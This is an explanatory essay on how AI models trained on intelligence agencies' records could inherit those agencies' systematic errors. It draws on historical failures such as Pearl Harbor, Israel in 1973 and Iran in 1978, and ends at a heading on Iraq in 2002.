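# Learning from historical intelligence failures to anticipate blind spots in AI advisors

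## What does it mean for an AI advisor to inherit a blind spot?

An intelligence failure is a serious misjudgement by a government's intelligence system. The system may miss a real threat, as American agencies did before the attacks of 11 September 2001, or report a threat that does not exist, as they did in 2002 with Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons. Many such failures stem from assumptions that analysts shared and repeated in one report after another. Intelligence agencies are now using AI models to work with their reports, and a model might pick up old assumptions along with the facts.

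Suppose a neighbouring state announces a large military exercise near the border, as it does every autumn. An analyst on the other side asks a language model, which her agency has trained on its own past assessments, whether the exercise could be cover for an attack. The model replies, fluently and with references, that the exercise fits the annual pattern, the neighbour's leaders have no interest in war, and routine training is the most likely explanation. Nothing in the agency's archive contradicts this, but how good the answer is depends on how the agency handled any earlier exercises that turned out to be more than training.

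Suppose an intelligence agency's archive covers 100 military exercises by neighbouring countries, three of which hid an attack, and the agency judged all 100 to be routine. Its judgements were 97 per cent accurate, but it missed all three attacks. A model that reproduces those judgements perfectly will have the same accuracy and miss the same attacks.

### Failure, surprise and blind spots

The agency in this example has a blind spot, meaning a class of cases on which an institution or a model repeatedly errs in the same direction without noticing. An agency that sometimes overrates a neighbour's hostility and sometimes underrates it is inaccurate, but it has no blind spot in this sense. A single bad call, however serious, is not a blind spot unless the agency would make the same call again.

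Intelligence failure often goes together with strategic surprise. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) defines strategic surprise as "an unforeseen event or development often driven by an adversary". For studying advice, it is more useful to define it as an event of national importance for which leaders had not prepared in time to act. By that definition, an attack can surprise leaders even if an analyst foresaw it, because the warning came late or nobody believed it. Intelligence can also fail without a surprise, as it did in the false alarm over Iraq.

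Scholars disagree about why intelligence failures happen. Balakrishnan and colleagues, writing for an American think tank and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, mention analysts who are short of time, short of data or "wedded to existing mental models". A shortage of data leaves gaps in the files, while attachment to a mental model slants them, which is harder to detect from the files alone.

Those files are the institutional record, which consists of the reports, assessments, databases and outcome logs that an organisation has written and kept. The record leaves out some of the thinking that produced it. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed "do not travel with the document" when a report is finished. If one analyst writes "routine" after a week of doubt and another writes it after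 ten minutes, both reports contain the same word, and a model trained on that word cannot tell the two cases apart.

The last term, AI advisor, means an AI system whose assessments, forecasts or recommendations people use when they decide. The definition depends on use, so a program that drafts a conclusion which a minister then acts on is an AI advisor even if its makers call it an editing tool. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret events for them because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations. An AI advisor adds a step to this delegation when the analyst a minister relies on relies in turn on a model.

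### How a language model learns from text

A language model acquires its knowledge through training, rather than from rules written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method, deep learning, as training on examples. The model is a network of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better.

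The basic training task for a language model is to predict the next piece of text. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "We assess that the exercise is routine". Given everything up to "is", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, perhaps 40 per cent to "routine" and 5 per cent to "cover". Because the actual next word is "routine", the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make "routine" slightly more probable in similar contexts. It repeats this process over an enormous amount of text. The process measures how well the model predicts the written sentence and never checks whether the assessment was correct, so the model can learn the analyst's mistake.

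Developers also train current models in other ways, and newer "reasoning" systems generate intermediate steps before they give a final answer. Such a system might detect that the fuel deliveries do not fit a training exercise, whatever the old reports concluded. A slanted record therefore makes a slanted answer more likely but does not guarantee one.

A lesson that fits the training text can fail in use for two reasons. One is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. A bakery that plans each morning's baking from two years of sales will bake far too much in the week when the office block across the road closes, because those sales were made while the offices were open. The other is spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. A commuter notices that the bus always comes just after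 a certain neighbour walks to the stop, so he starts leaving home when she does. She was only following the timetable, so his method stops working when she changes jobs. Machine-learning researchers call reliance on such a link a shortcut.

Both can happen to the model in the border case. If a new government next door has decided on war, twenty quiet autumns are a poor guide to this one. And if the model has learned to judge activity "routine" when the neighbour's announcements contain the phrase "annual exercise", it is relying on a shortcut that the neighbour controls. A state planning an attack has every reason to make its preparations look like last year's exercise.

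Experiments are needed to measure how badly current models cope with unfamiliar conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "unusual problems" among the things that AI systems still struggle with, and notes weaker performance in languages less common in the training data. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict performance in real work. An agency that tests its model on ordinary exercises would run into a version of this gap, because the test would contain hardly any of the cases the model most needs to get right.

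### Three routes from the record to the model

An agency's judgements can reach a model through general training, further training on the agency's files, or documents that software retrieves when somebody asks a question.

General training uses vast collections of mostly public text, which can include declassified assessments, memoirs by former officials and newspaper stories based on official briefings. These sources make up a tiny share of the text, which also includes material that corrects them, such as commission reports and histories. The corrections help most with famous failures. If no commission ever investigated a misjudgement, the training text contains nothing to mark it as wrong.

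In further training, an agency or its contractor continues adjusting a finished general model's weights on a smaller set of documents, so a few thousand reports can have far more influence than they would in the original training data. In the United States, this was still a plan in early 2026. Models in classified settings could read secret data to answer questions but could not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relayed reporting by MIT Technology Review. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained on classified material in accredited data centres, and the model would absorb the content of surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon intended to try the method on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

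Israel had gone further by then. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, based on a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, revealed in March 2025 that the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was training a language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. The Guardian's account, which the Irish Examiner carried as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, included experts' warnings that such systems can make biases worse. Unlike the data in the border example, intercepted conversations are raw material and contain no analyst's verdict for a model to copy. But they reflect the unit's choice of whom to listen to, so a model trained on them has little information about anyone the unit ignored.

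Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. Software searches a store of documents for passages that resemble the question and copies the best matches into the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. The CIA's OSIRIS platform seems to do something similar with open-source material. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, language models summarise the material and analysts put questions to a chatbot. An old error can enter through the search. A question about an exercise brings up earlier reports on exercises, nearly all of which concluded "routine", but the search may miss a cable about unusual orders of blood plasma because it shares few words with the question. The answer can cite its documents so that the analyst can check them, but if ten cited reports all rest on one assumption, she will take them as independent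 confirmation.

The route also affects how a blind spot can be repaired. An agency can withdraw a bad document from a retrieval store, or attach a warning to it, and the next answer will reflect the change. A bad lesson in the weights can't be removed from any single place, and the usual remedy is more training. An agency can use all the routes together, in which case cleaning the document store would leave the weights unchanged.

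### What intelligence agencies do with AI in 2026

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest public account of the agency's AI plans at a conference in Washington on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Analysts would get AI "coworkers" inside their software, and within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. He said the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would "draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Key judgments are the main conclusions at the head of an assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing else. Drafting them requires at least some of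 the thinking, so the coworkers fit the definition of an AI advisor whatever the agency intends.

It is unclear how much of the first report the AI produced on its own. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) took Ellis to mean that no human was involved, but the conference's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project, called the report "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. The difference matters a lot here because an analyst who revises a draft might catch an inherited error.

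CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) has been open about wanting speed. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, he promised "smart risks" and said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach, because none exists. He also announced a "data sprint" to standardise the agency's data, integrate its holdings and make them easier to find and exploit. Anyone worried about inherited errors should probably watch the data sprint more closely than the talk of coworkers, because it gives new tools access to more of the old record, including its mistakes. Ratcliffe still insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow".

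Other American agencies are also moving to adopt AI. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to help its analysts sift large stores of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects AI to make work that takes days or weeks go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reported in September that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 had ordered the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, and that the NSA planned a mission centre for the technology.

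Officials made most of these statements to suppliers and supporters, so they are better evidence of intentions than of daily practice, but the direction is fairly clear. In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, though newer models may now be able to. They advised analysts to treat model outputs as data points "rather than a source of finished intelligence". One year later, Ellis announced the AI-generated report.

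### The claim in four parts

The statement that an AI advisor inherits a blind spot combines four claims, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

| Claim | In the border case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The record contains a systematic error | The agency called every disguised attack routine | Its errors turn out to run in both directions |
| The model learns or repeats the error | With the agency's files, the model misses disguised attacks that it would otherwise flag | It misses just as many without the files |
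| The error survives the other material the model has processed | Histories, foreign news and inquiries fail to correct the answer | The model contradicts the files when outside evidence does |
| People act on it | The analyst passes "routine" up the line and nobody moves troops | Analysts check the answer and overrule it |

The second claim needs a comparison, because a model and an agency can make the same mistake without the model having inherited it. The attacker may have hidden the preparations so well that any observer would have missed them. Suppose a model with access to the files misses 16 of 20 disguised attacks. If the same model without the files also misses 16, the misses are due to the difficulty of the problem rather than the files. If it misses only six, the files account for ten of the misses. "Inherit" here means that difference, measured on cases that neither version saw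 in training.

There are good arguments for and against the third claim. A general model has processed much that the agency's analysts never wrote, including accounts of how other countries were caught out by exercises, and that ought to help. But outside material is plentiful only for events that outsiders could see. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that for some regions data may not exist in a form suitable for training, or nobody may have collected any. In those places, the agency's version may be almost the only one available. Journalists and allied services may also have believed what the agency believed, in which case their accounts would only make the error look better supported.

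The usual answer to the fourth claim is Ratcliffe's, that a person still decides. Automation bias counts against this answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny, and speakers at the April conference also worried about it, according to SCSP. Even a careful analyst faces another problem, because she learned her trade in the agency whose reports trained the model, perhaps from the people who wrote them. When the model classifies the exercise as routine, this matches what she already thought, and she may mistake her own office's opinion for a second opinion.

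The claim requires all four parts to be true, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each part has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the parts before it hold, the whole claim has about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The evidence for the parts also comes from different fields. Machine-learning experiments test what models learn and retain, while studies of people at work examine who follows the advice. Historians and official inquiries examine whether the files contain a systematic error, which intelligence scholars have been arguing about since Pearl Harbor.

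## Why do intelligence services fail to see attacks and upheavals coming?

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from a Japanese fleet attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and took it by surprise. The surprise is hard to explain because, as Copple (2024) shows in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, the Americans knew a good deal. A year earlier, a rear admiral in Hawaii had written to Navy leaders that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor. Ten days before the attack, the Navy warned its commanders to expect a "sudden aggressive move in any direction". About an hour before the attack, two privates at a radar station reported aircraft approaching the island. The lieutenant on duty assumed they were American bombers arriving from the mainland and told the privates to ignore them.

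Scholars have been explaining this failure and later ones for more than sixty years. They disagree about whether the trouble lies in the evidence, the analysts, the agencies or the leaders. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to train a model on an agency's files, because each explanation implies something different about what the files contain.

### A few signals in a lot of noise

The best-known explanation, from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), is that evidence pointing to the coming event ("signals") is hard to pick out from the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it ("noise"). Signs of an attack on Hawaii reached Washington together with signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Navy analysts in Hawaii expected an assault on British-ruled Malaya. Japan did attack Malaya at almost the same time, but even an accurate report can be noise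 if it draws attention away from the place that matters.

Whether something is a signal also depends on how often it appears when no attack is coming. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises: Pearl Harbor Revisited* treats warning as updating probabilities, and the border case from the previous section can illustrate this. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 exercises hide an attack, and that unusual fuel deliveries come before 80 per cent of the attacks and 20 per cent of the routine exercises. The deliveries would then come before 24 attacks and 194 routine exercises, so seeing them raises the chance of an attack from 3 per cent to about 11 per cent (24 out of 218). If they were equally common before both, the chance would stay at 3 per cent, even if the deliveries looked sinister in hindsight.

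A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 33 per cent. But if both reports came from the same truck driver, the estimate should stay at 11 per cent.

### Beliefs that filter the evidence

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, argued to the agency in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that sorting the evidence better won't help much if the analyst has already decided what it means. Jack Davis, another CIA veteran, summarised the argument in an introduction that *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) reproduces. In Heuer's view, the human mind copes badly with uncertainty, whether it comes from the situation itself or from an enemy's deception. People notice information that supports a judgement they already hold more vividly than information against it, and knowing about this tendency does little by itself to correct it.

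In a once-confidential essay for the CIA, A. R. Northridge blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor largely on a faulty stereotype of Japan. Karam's *Missing Revolution* (2017) found that American officials were unwilling to update their assessments of events in Iraq before the 1958 revolution.

A belief that analysts share can be hard to find in their reports, because they see no need to state it. Davis (2002) gives an example in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, American analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. This assumption was so widely shared that they rarely examined it, and they did not spell out how heavily their conclusion depended on it. Someone reading those reports later would find the conclusion repeated, but might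 have to infer the reason for it.

In *Why Intelligence Fails*, a book about the Iranian revolution and the Iraq war, Robert Jervis (2010) faulted analysts for leaving assumptions unstated and rival hypotheses untested, according to E-International Relations. But Jervis also thought that analysts believed Iraq had banned weapons mainly because this made the most sense given the government's past behaviour. The assumptions that mislead analysts in a rare case are often the same ones that make them right the rest of the time, so discarding them would lead to more errors in ordinary cases.

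### Missing facts, divided agencies and leaders who do not listen

Sometimes an agency fails because it never had the decisive facts. In *Forecasting a Hurricane*, Bar-Joseph compares Israeli and American estimates of the Iranian revolution. He concludes that the Israelis did better mainly because their representatives knew the country's language, history and culture and could talk to local people, while the Americans completely lacked these tools. If he is right, better analysis in Washington would have helped little, because the analysts had too little information.

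In other cases the government has the facts, but no one person has them all. At Pearl Harbor, the Navy did not give Army intelligence in Hawaii its war warning or the news that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, often a sign that a country expects to abandon its embassies within days. The Army did not tell the Navy about its own suspicion, which turned out to be mistaken, about coded phrases in Japanese weather broadcasts. Copple attributes this to orders that both services tell as few people as possible, to protect their sources. The 9/11 Commission later described a similar problem among American agencies as a failure to "connect the dots".

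In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that major intelligence failures come less from analysts overlooking relevant data than from the psychology of the leaders they serve, who often dismiss correct estimates. He kept this view in his later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, where he wrote, "Failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence" (quoted in a CIA review).

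Betts also argued that no reorganisation can abolish intelligence failure, because the evidence is ambiguous and a cure for one error tends to encourage another. In his notes, he gives the example of Cyprus in 1974, when American leaders contributed to a failure by focusing on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis. The year before, the Arab attack on Israel had surprised officials largely because they disregarded warning signs that contradicted finished analysis. A rule of trusting finished analysis would have helped over Cyprus but hurt in 1973. Betts likened intelligence work to Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players cannot see their opponent's pieces or moves (Federation of American Scientists, 2007).

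Analysts also face a trade-off between misses and false alarms. According to Davis, an analyst who waits for hard evidence usually warns too late, while one who warns without it may not be believed. False alarms make the next warning harder to believe. In May 1973, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, challenged his intelligence officers over the danger of war. No war came, and when he was right in October, he had lost the credibility to persuade anyone. Constant reassurance produces a much better track record. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

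The political scientist Erik Dahl gives a different reason for inaction in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He argues that broad warnings are common but leaders rarely act on them, because such warnings don't tell them what to do. Attacks are more often prevented when leaders who are willing to listen receive precise intelligence about a particular plot. The rear admiral's letter about Pearl Harbor was a broad warning. It named the target correctly, but a commander could not keep every aircraft on alert for a year because of it. Copple accepts that leaders want precision but thinks they should learn to act without it. In her view, the two commanders in Hawaii had ample warning and lost their chance by waiting for something clearer.

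These explanations overlap, and Pearl Harbor fits nearly all of them. They lead to quite different expectations about the written record, though.

| Explanation | What the files should contain | What a model could get from them |
|---|---|---|
| Signals lost in noise | Real warnings, scattered among many misleading reports | Perhaps the warnings, if it can tell them from the rest |
| Beliefs filter evidence | Contrary facts in raw reports, and confident conclusions in finished ones | The mistaken belief, especially if it has only the finished reports |
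| Collection gaps | Little or nothing about the decisive facts | No warning |
| Divided agencies | Part of the picture in each agency's files | A warning only if somebody combines the files |
| Leaders do not listen | Correct warnings, plainly stated | A better judgement than the leaders made |
| Warnings too broad | Many general warnings and few precise ones | More general warnings |

### The trouble with studying only failures

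Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from disasters. Choosing cases by the outcome a study is supposed to explain is a mistake that social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable. If a researcher interviews only people whose houses have burned down, many of them will remember a strange smell in the kitchen that week. She can't tell whether strange smells have anything to do with fires unless she also talks to people whose houses are still standing.

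Intelligence scholars know that the available cases overrepresent failures, but they have trouble avoiding this bias. Governments are more likely to keep successes secret. A good warning may also look like a false alarm, because an attacker who has lost surprise may call off the attack. Davis noted in 2002 that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful warnings. Bar-Joseph's comparison helps because it includes a service that got Iran right, but it covers only two countries and one revolution.

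Researchers who add successes to the sample must still decide what counts as one. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to simple labels of success or failure, which people usually apply after the event and without defining them. She proposes judging each warning on how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the warning was communicated within the organisation, and how seriously decision-makers took it. Each criterion gets one of five grades: full success, near success, mixed result, significant failure or complete failure. An accurate warning that a minister ignored would get a high grade for analysis and a low one for the political response.

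Ikani counts the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success, even though the invasion went ahead, because the warning was accurate and the Biden administration accepted it. The French and German governments did not believe it, and she attributes much of their doubt to earlier American failures, particularly over Iraq.

Under her scheme, a grader has to make three judgements in hindsight instead of one, and two graders may well disagree. The scheme would still help anyone preparing old cases as training data. If the only label is "failure", a model may learn that an accurate assessment was wrong when the problem was that nobody acted on it.

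### Were the warnings in the files at all?

Almost every row of the table is based on the assumption that somebody had written down a useful warning. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz calls a version of this assumption the "First Law of Intelligence Failure", the idea that the signals were there before the failure and somebody could have found them. Historians can nearly always find a few alarming documents after a disaster, but they less often check how many equally alarming documents date from years when nothing happened.

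Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) made that check in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, using declassified US State Department cables. They chose two events that many people consider intelligence failures, the fall of the Shah of Iran in February 1979 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. For comparison, they used the quieter years from 1973 to the mid-1970s, when officials rightly raised no alarm. After removing duplicates and damaged texts, they kept 14,202 of the 15,684 cables they had collected on Afghanistan and 31,326 of the 45,385 on Iran.

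A language model turned each cable into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share no words. "The garrison has mutinied" would be close to "soldiers are refusing orders" and far from "apricot exports rose in May". A computer can then measure how unusual a cable is, or how much the general subject matter shifts from month to month.

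To look for signals in the noise, Kern and colleagues divided the cables into overlapping 90-day periods and compared each cable only with others from around the same time. They compressed the 1,024 numbers to five, because distances become almost meaningless when there are too many dimensions. A program then grouped similar cables together, and they treated any cable that belonged to no group as an outlier and therefore a possible signal. Because the result depends on how strict the program is, they ran it with nine combinations of settings and kept the cables that were outliers in at least three.

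To find patterns across many cables, they measured the whole stream of reporting. For each 30-day period, they calculated the average position of the cables and how widely the cables spread around it. Another program looked for abrupt changes in either number. A sudden move in the average would suggest that diplomats had started writing about something new, even if no single cable stood out.

The unusual cables did not become more frequent as the crises approached, and were slightly more common in the first half of the period than in the second. Some of the early ones look prophetic now, such as cables from 1974 and 1975 about instability under Afghanistan's president and growing Soviet influence over his army. But the government didn't collapse in those years, so a prediction of imminent collapse would have been a false alarm. Iranian student protests also led to unusual cables in 1973 and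 1976, but no revolution occurred in those years. Unusual cables also covered subjects other than unrest, such as the dried apricot trade, which was the topic of one of the strongest outliers in the Afghan collection.

Abrupt changes in content became more frequent as the crises approached, more clearly for Afghanistan than for Iran. The Afghan cables shifted around the turn of 1977 and again about a year later, with further changes towards 1979. For Iran, the program found four to eight changes, depending on the settings, and noticeable ones began in late 1977. None was exceptionally large compared with earlier fluctuations. An analyst using this program at the time would have seen that the subject was changing, but not that a government was about to fall.

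Kern and colleagues conclude that the First Law does not hold uniformly, and that analysts faced a steady flow of ambiguous information rather than a sudden surge of clear warnings. This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thinner than the number of cables suggests. They ran no significance tests because, they argue, nobody can name the date when success turned into failure, so it is unclear whether the small excess of outliers in the early years is more than chance. They also describe the proportion of signals as roughly constant in one place and as lower before failure in another. The safest conclusion is that they found no surge of unusual cables.

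A bigger problem is that a cable can be worded unusually without being useful evidence. The apricots were unusual but had no bearing on a revolution. More worryingly, the method could miss a warning because many people were giving it. One diplomat's report of a riot in a quiet season stands out, but if fifty diplomats report riots in the same three months, the program groups their similar cables together and counts none as an outlier. This might also explain why outliers became a little rarer towards the crises while changes in overall content became more common, although Kern and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

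The cables are also only one of the sources that analysts had at the time. Analysts could consult military and secret reporting too, and a sign that looks ambiguous in a cable might have become clear beside a satellite photograph. The collection includes plenty of material on trade and culture, but archivists had removed messages between the State Department and other agencies, and some of the most sensitive passages remain blacked out.

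An earlier, narrower study of the Iran cables, *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution* (Connelly, Hicks and colleagues, 2021), combined a close reading of memoirs and documents with statistics on the volume of cable traffic and the sentiment of the language. It found that American officials in Iran reported the protests but did not stress how serious the situation was until too late, while officials in Washington were distracted by other events. Connelly and colleagues also considered the diplomatic reporting on Iran better than the secret intelligence, so relying on cables is somewhat less of a weakness in that case.

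The two studies agree that the Iran cables as a whole gave no strong, early warning, but they differ about what was missing. According to Kern and colleagues, the cables before the crisis were hard to tell apart from those of calmer years. According to Connelly and colleagues, the cables reported the facts about the protests without emphasizing them. This difference matters for an AI advisor because a model that copied the tone of the cables would be as calm as the diplomats were, whereas one that counted the protests and judged their seriousness for itself might have done better. Neither study tried this. The programs that Kern and colleagues used measure similarity and change. They cannot judge what a report implies about the future, which a current language model could at least attempt.

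### What no model could recover

If the files really contained no signal that distinguished a coming attack from a quiet year, no model could find one. As with the fuel deliveries, evidence that is equally likely in either case doesn't change the probability of an attack, so a more powerful model would only reach the same estimate faster. To do better, it would need information from elsewhere, such as foreign newspapers, commercial satellite images or a diplomat who speaks the language.

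Such a miss would not count as an inherited blind spot either, since the model would make it with or without the agency's files. The cable studies do not settle whether Afghanistan and Iran were cases of this kind, because a search that finds no signal may have been too crude to detect one.

An advisor can be more or less useful even when there is no signal to find. In the border case, the agency's old reports would lead a model to answer "routine". If the archive also recorded what happened after each exercise, a better answer would be that about three in a hundred exercises have hidden an attack. Suppose calling up some reserves costs $1 million and being caught unprepared costs $100 million more. At a 3% chance of attack, staying unprepared has an expected cost of $3 million, so the call-up is worth paying for if it prevents most of the damage, even though any given exercise is probably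 routine.

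## What did the files contain before four well-known failures?

In 1973, Israel had detailed reports on the Egyptian army, while in 1978 American agencies had hardly anything on the clergy who were about to take over Iran. These two failures are among the best documented, along with the false alarm over Iraq in 2002 and the failure to anticipate the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, because inquiries later examined the files and published at least some of their findings.

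For each failure, we can imagine that an agency had trained a language model on its files the day before it happened, and work out what the model would have learned. This thought experiment is a good way to find out which mistakes the files would have encouraged, but it isn't a measurement, and a capable model might have avoided those mistakes by reasoning.

### Israel, October 1973

At the beginning of 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until its air force could strike deep into Israel, above all at the airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis still call this theory "the conception".

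The theory had a sound basis. Israel had won the war of 1967 largely by destroying Egypt's air force on the ground, and an agent close to the Egyptian president had supplied evidence that Egypt's leaders wanted long-range bombers before they fought again. But the theory was out of date by the end of 1972, because President Anwar Sadat had told his generals to prepare a limited war with the weapons they had. Their troops would cross the Suez Canal and stay within range of their own anti-aircraft missiles, so Egypt no longer needed to reach Israel's airfields.

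Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that Israeli intelligence had ample evidence that the Egyptian and Syrian armies, its main targets, intended to attack. In the two weeks before the attack, King Hussein of Jordan told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces had moved into attack positions. Aerial photographs showed an unprecedented number of guns along the canal, and the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families home.

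Egypt said it was holding an exercise, and most Israeli analysts believed it. On 5 October, military intelligence circulated a long report that accurately listed the threatening signs. But in its fortieth paragraph, the analysts favored the theory over this evidence, writing that the probability of war was low because Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed.

At least one officer read the evidence differently. In the first days of October, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer at Southern Command, wrote two reports arguing that the exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not forward them to headquarters.

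Experience also seemed to support the theory. Egyptian build-ups in late 1971, late 1972 and the spring of 1973 had all ended without war. The chief of staff lost his credibility over the false alarm that spring, whereas the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had called war unlikely. Historians still argue over whether Sadat was bluffing then or had planned an attack and postponed it, in which case the alarm was more justified than it seemed.

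On the night of 5 October, the agent warned that war would begin the next day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, when Israel had just begun to call up its reserves.

The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In April 1974, the commission blamed military intelligence for clinging to the conception and for promising the army more warning than it could guarantee. It recommended removing Zeira, three other intelligence officers and the chief of staff. It did not hold Meir or her defence minister responsible, which many Israelis thought unjust.

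Scholars still disagree about how widely analysts shared the conception. According to *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph says there were "many voices inside Military Intelligence" warning of danger and that Zeira ignored them. On this view, the fault lay mainly with a few powerful people. Zeira later argued that the agent had been working for Egypt all along, which would mean that Egypt had written part of Israel's archive. Bar-Joseph rejects that claim.

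Bar writes that American intelligence accepted Israel's mistaken view that the troop movements were an exercise and passed it back to Israel, which took it as support. Both countries' files would then have contained the same opinion, which appeared to come from two sources.

A model trained on the Israeli files on 5 October would have learned that Egyptian build-ups end without war, as every recent one had. It would also have learned from that day's report to follow a page of alarming facts with the conclusion "low probability". Siman-Tov's reports might not have been in its training data, because his superior had not passed them on.

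### Iran, 1977–79

At a New Year's Eve dinner in Tehran in 1977, President Jimmy Carter called Iran "an island of stability". American intelligence agreed. A CIA study that August had assumed that the Shah, Iran's monarch, would play an active part in the country's life well into the 1980s. The Shah had survived serious unrest in 1953 and in 1963, when his army crushed the riots that followed the arrest of the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini. He had a large army and a feared secret police, SAVAK, and analysts took for granted that he would use them if he had to.

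American agencies collected little that could have tested this belief. The CIA's most valued operations in Iran were listening posts in the north that monitored Soviet missile tests. The Shah could close them whenever he liked, so American officials avoided contacts with his opponents that might offend him. They knew some of the secular politicians who wanted a constitutional monarchy, but very few of the clerics or bazaar merchants. The Shah was also being treated for cancer, which he kept secret from them.

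American, British, French and Israeli services relied on SAVAK to judge the mood of the country, which Bar considers the root of the failure. They assumed that a regime's own police would know what its people thought. But an agency whose main task is to keep the country stable won't tell foreigners, or even its own ruler, that it has failed.

He also describes a "streetlight effect", named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. An agency asks for information on subjects it already knows about, and the answers reinforce its belief that those subjects are the ones that matter. In Iran, intelligence collection focused on the court, the army and the oil industry, while the revolution was organised in mosques.

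Protests spread across Iran through 1978, but American intelligence assessments hardly changed. In August the CIA judged that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". In late September, three weeks after soldiers shot demonstrators in a Tehran square, the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah to remain in power for another ten years. A national estimate, which would have combined the views of all the agencies, went through several drafts that year but was never issued. In a November cable entitled "Thinking the Unthinkable", the American ambassador raised the possibility that the Shah would fall. The Shah left the country on 16 January 1979, and his last government fell on 11 February.

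The CIA asked the political scientist Robert Jervis to find out what had gone wrong. In his post-mortem, later published in *Why Intelligence Fails*, he emphasized how analysts had reasoned. They believed that the Shah would crack down if the situation became really serious. He did not crack down with full force, so they concluded that it was not yet serious. Only the Shah's failure to act when he was about to lose power could have proved them wrong, and by then a warning would have been useless. Jervis also found that analysts had underrated religion as a political force.

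Staff of the U.S. House intelligence committee instead blamed American leaders, concluding in January 1979 that their long attachment to the Shah had discouraged intelligence collection and kept them from heeding warnings in current reports. Bar counts Israel among the countries surprised by the Iranian revolution, whereas Bar-Joseph thinks the Israelis did clearly better than the Americans (see the previous section). They may be judging different things, since an intelligence service can notice that a ruler is in trouble without foreseeing who will replace him.

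The Iran cables that Kern and colleagues analysed contained no sudden surge of warnings, which fits Bar's account better than the idea that somebody overlooked a decisive document. But their method could not detect the error Jervis described, because an analyst can make that error even with good reports.

A model trained on the American files in August 1978 would have learned that the Shah survives unrest. If asked who might replace him, it would probably have named the politicians the embassy knew, because the files contained much more about them. The worst effect might have been misplaced confidence, since the model could hardly have distinguished a revolutionary organisation that nobody had reported on from one that didn't exist.

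Bar argues that Western, Arab and Israeli services repeated the mistake before the Arab uprisings that began in 2010, by trusting the security agencies of ageing rulers. If so, the failure in Iran reflected a recurring blind spot.

### Iraq, 2002

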